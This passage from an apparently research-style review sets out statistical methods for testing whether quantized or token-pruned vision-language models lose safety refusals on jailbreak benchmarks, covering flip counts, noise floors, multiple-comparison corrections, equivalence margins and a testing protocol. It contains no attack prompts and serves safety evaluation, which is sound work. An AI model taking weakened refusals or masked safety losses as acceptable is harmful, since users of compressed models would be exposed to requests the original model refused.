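| Baseline model, other software or hardware | 2.4% to 2.8% | 0.0 to +0.1 |
| Weights and activations in eight bits (FP8) | 8.7% | 0.0 |
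| KV cache and attention in eight bits | 9.0% | −0.8 |
| Weights in four bits | 12.6% | −1.7 |

The second and third rows from the bottom have nearly the same share of flips, but only the version with the eight-bit cache shows a loss of accuracy. In the FP8 version, about 2,200 answers changed, with a net difference of about ten. A similar number changed in the version with the eight-bit cache, but about 200 more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

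The first two rows give a noise floor. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who report the effect of quantization as the number of flips beyond those caused by restarting the model or changing its software. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) uses a stricter control, comparing quantization with equally large disturbances built from the real rounding error. It also cites a text-only comparison in which quantization broke the refusals that were weakest at full precision.

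Balanced flips can still raise the potential harm if the lost refusals concern more serious requests than the new refusals. Breaking the flips down by subject would reveal this. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), a text-only study, breaks flips down by social group. It gives confidence intervals for the difference between the two directions and finds that quantization can affect some groups more in one direction than the other.

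### Many methods and many benchmarks

A study that compares several compression methods on several benchmarks has many chances to find a difference that isn't there. With 15 independent comparisons and no true effects, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

Wang and colleagues report 15 such comparisons for selective token pruning. Calculated as independent samples, with 504, 500 and 280 items, they give these values of z:

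| Method | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 2.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| HiPrune | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| PruMerge | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| FasterVLM | 4.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| FitPrune | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Nine of the 15 results exceed 1.96, while chance alone would produce about one. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, which raises the threshold to 2.94. Seven results still pass, four on MM-SafetyBench and three on FigStep. TRIM's increase on MM-SafetyBench doesn't, so a paper that tested all five methods but published only that result would make it look stronger than it is.

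Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the higher ASR on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. On JailBreakV-28K, none of the increases is significant by this calculation. However, the 15 results aren't independent, because all five methods share one baseline result per benchmark. If that result happened to be too low, all five increases for that benchmark would be too large.

Researchers may also want a single verdict across benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to get one:

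- The pooled test adds up the lost and gained items from all benchmarks and treats them as one large test. It works best if compression does similar damage everywhere.
- The max drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and compares it with the strongest evidence that chance would typically produce among that many benchmarks.
- Fisher's method combines the probabilities from the separate tests. Two benchmarks with a probability of 10% each give a combined probability of 5.6%.

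These tests can disagree. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with eight-bit weights, the pooled test gave a probability of 21%, while the max drop test gave 1.4% and Fisher's method gave 1.3%. A pooled test would be a particularly bad choice for FastV on Qwen2.5-VL, because the extra refusals on HADES would hide the complete loss of refusals on SafeBench.

Kübler and colleagues test only for losses, which is reasonable for accuracy. But compression may also make a VLM safer, so a safety comparison should normally test for changes in both directions. Testing both directions doubles the one-sided probabilities from an exact paired test.

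### "No significant difference" and equal safety

A test with few items will rarely find a difference, even if there is one (*Certifying Compressed Language Models*, 2026). To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Without pairing, that is 9 points for VLMSafe-420 and 12 points for a 280-item version of JailBreakV-28K. A variant that is ten points less safe on this version of JailBreakV-28K would still pass as unchanged about a third of the time.

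To claim that two models are equally safe, researchers first have to set an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would tolerate. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and the other to rule out an equally large gain. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* uses a margin of 2 points, the smallest difference its authors think could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Only 4 of its 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks met this margin. One way of running the models produced an overall difference that was statistically significant but within the margin, so the effect was real but too small to matter by that standard.

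By the same standard, the NF4 result is inconclusive. Its unpaired 90% interval runs from −10.6 to +0.4 points, which includes both no change and a large loss of refusals. Wang and colleagues describe the ASR under random token pruning as "statistically stable" and use this to argue that losing tokens doesn't by itself make a model less safe. But on MM-SafetyBench, the 90% interval for random pruning runs from about −7.7 to +2.5 points. This makes an increase as large as TRIM's unlikely, but it doesn't show that the ASR stayed the same.

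Demonstrating equality takes far more items than most of these tests have. If compression has no net effect and 10% of items are discordant, a paired test needs about

n = 0.10 × (2.93 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,100

items to have an 80% chance of confirming equality within 2 points. With 20% discordant, it needs twice as many. VLMSafe-420 couldn't meet this margin with 10% discordant even if both models had exactly the same refusal rate, since the 90% interval would still extend 2.5 points in each direction.

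Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can always choose one wide enough to contain their interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins calculated from its own data, but treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equality. It calls a result inconclusive if that limit is too wide to be useful.

A fixed cut-off applied to a measured rate doesn't replace a statistical test either. Kadadekar labels some quantized text-only models "hidden-danger" based partly on a measured drop in refusals of at least 10 points, but acknowledges running no formal equivalence tests. The drops are nearly all multiples of 1/220, which suggests that the study used 220 prompts. For Mistral 7B with GPTQ, the measured drop is 12.3 points, with an unpaired margin of error of up to 9.3 points. That is good evidence of some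 drop, but the true figure could easily be below the 10-point cut-off. Drops of more than 50 points far exceed this margin.

### A protocol for comparing a compressed variant with its baseline

The following procedure would separate most of the explanations for a changed rate:

1. Before running anything, choose the main measure and the equivalence margin, and estimate how many items the test needs. A small pilot can supply the share of discordant items.
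2. Give both models the same items, system prompt, chat template, image processing and decoding settings, in the same software if possible. Kübler and colleagues tested a four-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B whose accuracy fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. The loss was much smaller in other software, and they suspect a bug in the first program.
3. Run the baseline at least twice. The flips between its own runs are the noise floor for the compressed variant.
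4. Add a matched benign pair for each harmful item, and test separately whether each model can read or recognise what the images show. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests whether VLMs will locate objects for harmful purposes, reports refusals of harmful requests, over-refusal and capability separately.
5. Have the judge label coherence, refusal and harmful help separately for each response. The judge should see the image but not which model wrote the response, and the responses should be in random order.
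6. Have people who don't know which model wrote which response check all the discordant items and a random sample of the others.
7. For each benchmark and kind of item, report the number of lost and new refusals, the paired test, a confidence interval and the result for the equivalence margin. Do the same for harmful responses. Correct for the number of comparisons, and resample whole groups if many items share a request.

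Step 6 uses human labour efficiently because the discordant items determine the measured difference. Suppose a judge finds 40 lost and 20 new refusals among 500 items, which gives a z of 2.6. If people find that ten of the lost refusals were still refusals, but in unusual words, 30 losses and 20 gains remain and z falls to 1.4. The random sample matters too, because the judge may have missed some flips. If people find 5 missed flips in a sample of 100 from the other 440 items, there are probably about 22 in total, slightly more than the 20 new refusals the judge found.

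Researchers can shorten the test by dropping items that almost never flip. Kübler and colleagues ran their text-only baseline ten times with slightly random decoding on 12,032 exam questions and removed the 5,604 whose score never changed. The remaining questions still contained 86% of the flips caused by four-bit weights. In safety testing, however, this method would drop the requests a baseline refuses every time. Those may include the most dangerous ones, and researchers would not notice if a variant began to comply with them.

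### What publishers report

Many users download a VLM that someone else has quantized, so they depend on whatever tests the publisher ran. None of the studies described here surveyed whether publishers of quantized open-weight VLMs report safety results for the quantized versions themselves. The closest evidence concerns research papers on text-only models. Kübler and colleagues found that most publications on compression methods list accuracy figures without showing how certain the differences are. Their example is a large study by Kurtic and colleagues, which reports the difference in average accuracy across benchmarks.

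A safety score for the original model doesn't measure the compressed file's safety, since the compressed file has different weights. Even a score for the compressed file may not hold when the file runs in other software, as the 70B example shows. A publisher that already tests both versions on the same requests could also report the numbers of lost and new refusals with almost no extra work, and users could then run the paired test themselves.
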